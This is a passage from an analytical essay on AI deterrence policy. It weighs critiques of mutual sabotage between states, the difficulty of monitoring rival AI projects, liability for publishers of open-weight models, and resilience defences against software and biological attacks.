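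That is a sensible division of labour, but it means the best-known proposal for AI deterrence has little to offer against the misuse recorded so far in insurgencies, plots and extortion. Bombing another country's data centres would not prevent such misuse, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects most of the coming harm to be of this kind. He foresees a long series of separate dangers, such as an engineered pathogen or an attack on infrastructure, few of them the work of a great power.

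Deterrence between states might indirectly help limit AI misuse. If the threat of sabotage persuaded the United States and China to inspect each other's AI projects, the inspectors could also check how well each country protected its model weights from theft. Neither government has agreed to anything like this.

### No clear threshold

Governments would find it much harder to agree that a rival's AI had become intolerable than to agree that a nuclear weapon had gone off. In *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay for the Modern War Institute, Rehman (2025) expects people to accept only gradually that superintelligence has arrived, especially if it doesn't resemble human intelligence. Its effects may be gradual too. Electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through economies, and a country's ability to adopt a technology widely often mattered more than having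 invented it. Mazarr likewise expects many small advances, arriving in some fields long before others.

Hendrycks and Khoja do name a threshold, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves, each generation designing the next. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that this might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put it at months to years, and that if it proves too fast, governments can agree on an earlier warning sign.

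They also deny that deterrence needs exact limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Courts also apply inexact standards such as "reasonable". The cyber example is suggestive, though the grid may have survived for other reasons, such as an enemy saving its access for a war. The legal comparison is weaker, because a court can hear both sides and its mistakes can be corrected on appeal, while a government deciding whether to bomb a data centre must judge its own case quickly.

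The proposed threshold is also hard to measure, even in public models. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. An intelligence agency would have to judge the quality of AI research in a rival's secret laboratory without reading the papers. There may also be no single day on which AI goes from helping researchers to replacing them.

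### Poor visibility

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, points out that spies can see chips, data centres and electricity use, but not a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less computing than its American competitors. Monitoring is also difficult because development is spread over many laboratories and may advance in sudden jumps. And because spying on a project looks much like stealing from it, monitoring can alarm a rival it was meant to reassure.

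Most alarms about a rival's AI projects could be false even if its spies' targets are usually judged correctly. Suppose that 5 percent of the rival's large projects are real attempts at dominance, and that spies raise the alarm for 90 percent of those and for 10 percent of the harmless ones. Real attempts then produce alarms in 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5 percent of all cases, and harmless projects in 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5 percent, so about two alarms in three are false. A government that attacked after every alarm would mostly hit data centres with harmless uses, such as running a national cloud service, but if it waited for certainty it might act too late.

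Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but they blame the race for it. They argue that rivals will spy on one another and consider sabotage whether or not anyone names the situation, and that their plan would at least add inspections and regular talks. This is their best reply, and it shifts the disagreement to whether governments really are inclined to attack. Mazarr sees little sign so far that they are. American officials think they are ahead, and most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a long contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as inventing it. If he is right, openly threatening sabotage could create the fear it is meant to manage.

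### Escalation

The RAND critics also doubt that either country could carry out the threat. A serious attempt to stop a rival's AI programme would mean hitting hundreds of targets in the rival country, which Mazarr thinks impossible without nuclear weapons. If each side believed the threat anyway, it would have a reason to strike first or to race faster. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He thinks the proposal reverses Cold War logic, because peace between the superpowers depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike.

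In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also argue that neither the United States nor China may ever get the decisive lead that would justify an attack, because the two seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country whose AI did its own research could suddenly pull far ahead.

Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) compare sabotage to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is now weaker in one respect, because MAIM depends on rivals seeing into one another's projects. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since the strikes of June 2025, so the attackers can see less than they could before.

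The two camps also give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening them too much, since a rival might see that as preparation for a rush to superintelligence. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, and formally promise not to attack China's. His former co-author Mueller takes a similar position with Frelinger in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), which draws on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry and proposes deterring conflict by making the AI sector more resilient.

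Hardening laboratories has a clear advantage in reducing the risk of misuse. A laboratory that Chinese or American intelligence can easily penetrate is probably easier for criminals to penetrate too, and the model weights they might steal are the most dangerous thing in it.

### When the publisher is known and the user is not

Nuclear attribution traces an explosion to a group, and then to the state that armed it. The supplier of an open-weight model is known from the day of release, as Moonshot is for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But investigators may never learn which of the people who downloaded the model used it in an attack, or whether the attacker used that model at all, because a stolen password looks the same whichever program guessed it.

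Misuse of a closed model leaves much better evidence than misuse of an open-weight one. The extortionist's requests were on Anthropic's servers, but if he had used an open-weight model, police might have had to find the record of them on a seized laptop.

Another problem, suggested by Lieber and Press's figures, is that governments search less hard for perpetrators when fewer people die, and so identify them less often. Recorded cases of AI use in violence average just over two deaths each, and only about 40 percent of terrorist attacks with death tolls in that range had an identified perpetrator. Most computer extortion kills nobody. The harms that AI has made easier so far are therefore ones that governments investigate least.

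Identifying a model's publisher also does not help deterrence in the way that identifying a nuclear supplier does. Pakistan could choose not to give a bomb to a particular group, but Moonshot gave its model to everybody, without intending any attack, and no government would threaten war over that. Rehman notes that Cold War deterrence developed among governments with tight control over weapons that others could count. Private companies that publish models are not governments, and once a model is released, they cannot control the copies and others cannot count them.

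### Whether liability could replace retaliation

A court could, however, order a publisher to pay damages. This threat is more credible than retaliation because courts award damages every day. In the deterrence condition, *C* becomes the damages and *G* the expected profit from publishing.

Suppose a company expects to gain $500 million by releasing a model's weights, and the release carries a 1 percent chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, twice the gain, so a company that had to pay for all of it would not release the weights. But a company worth only $5 billion can't pay more than that. Its expected payment falls to $50 million, a tenth of the gain, so it releases them.

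Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap, because the insurer would charge for the risk before the release. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has required US nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance and has limited their total liability. Insurers can use decades of operating data to price the risk of a reactor accident, but nobody has comparable data on AI disasters. An insurer that underestimated the risk could go bankrupt in the same event as its customer.

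Victims would also struggle to prove that the model made a difference. In the Delhi bombing, for example, the attackers had plenty of other help. If victims could prove it only three times in ten, the $50 million would fall to $15 million. Even if they won in an American court, they would have trouble collecting from a company whose assets are in Beijing. They would have nobody to sue if an anonymous user had removed a model's guardrails and posted the altered copy.

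Liability could still considerably influence large American companies that keep their models on their own servers. They have money to lose, they keep records, and they can reduce the risk every day by improving guardrails and closing accounts. Liability has to influence publishers of open weights before release. The law would have to be written carefully, because a company that expects to pay for every incident has a reason to hide incidents, just as a government has a reason to hide that it has lost uranium.

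### Making attacks fail

Punishment could not deter the scattered group in the first table, whatever the chance of catching it, but denial, which makes an attack less likely to succeed, might. The expected gain *G* is *p* × *B*, where *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds and *B* is its value to the attacker if it does. If success is worth 20 to the group and the chance is one half, the gain is 10. Suppose the money, time and risk to its members add up to 2. Once defences bring the chance of success below 10 percent, the attempt is no longer worth making, even for people who do not care what happens to them afterwards.

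Defenders can do very little at the last moment about a nuclear bomb hidden in a city. Shelter reduces deaths from fallout, but not from the blast near the bomb. Nuclear defence by denial therefore happens much earlier, at the stores of uranium and plutonium.

Defenders have far more options with software. Once a developer has written a fix, copying it costs almost nothing, as does copying the model that found the flaw. Project Glasswing was an attempt to distribute those fixes before attackers could exploit the flaws. Other defences don't require finding every flaw. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can refuse to pay an extortionist, and a power company that can run its equipment by hand can survive the loss of its computers.

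Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call this kind of resilience the most neglected part of managing AI's risks and want to make it central. They look beyond aligning models and preventing their spread because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Moonshot's publication of the K3.1 Pro weights six days before their essay appeared supports that expectation. But they are announcing a new research organisation in the essay, and so far they offer a programme of work more than proof that resilience can keep up.

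One of their own arguments gives a reason for doubt. They think AI will change society no faster than people and organisations can change, and expect this to limit its effects. But the same slowness limits defenders. A criminal can start using a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may need months to test a patch. Organisations are also adding new weak points. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that damaging incidents may become a permanent condition, so a country should judge AI by its benefits minus the costs of those incidents.

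### The limits of defence against a biological attack

Unlike software, the human body cannot be updated remotely. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, an extraordinarily fast 326 days later. Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted a goal of 100 days, but a contagious disease can spread widely in that time. If an outbreak begins with 100 cases and nothing interrupts its growth, the number of cases after *t* days is 100 × 2^(*t*/*d*), where *d* is the number of days it takes to double.

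| Time to double | Cases after 100 days |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 2 million |
| 14 days | 14,000 |
| 28 days | 1,200 |

Slowing the spread matters a lot while people wait for a vaccine. Good masks, cleaner indoor air and early detection work against many germs, so governments can prepare them without knowing which germ an attacker will choose. Finding a fast-growing outbreak a week sooner halves the number of cases at every later date.

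These defences reduce the harm, but they may not deter. A group that hoped to kill millions might give up if it expected to kill hundreds, but Aum Shinrikyo went ahead with an attack that killed thirteen. An attacker could also release a germ in several cities at once, or pick one that spreads before people feel ill, and the outbreak would have time to grow in the country with the weakest health service. Physical defences also take longer to put in place than a software patch, which can be copied to a million machines in hours, because somebody has to buy, install and maintain each air filter.
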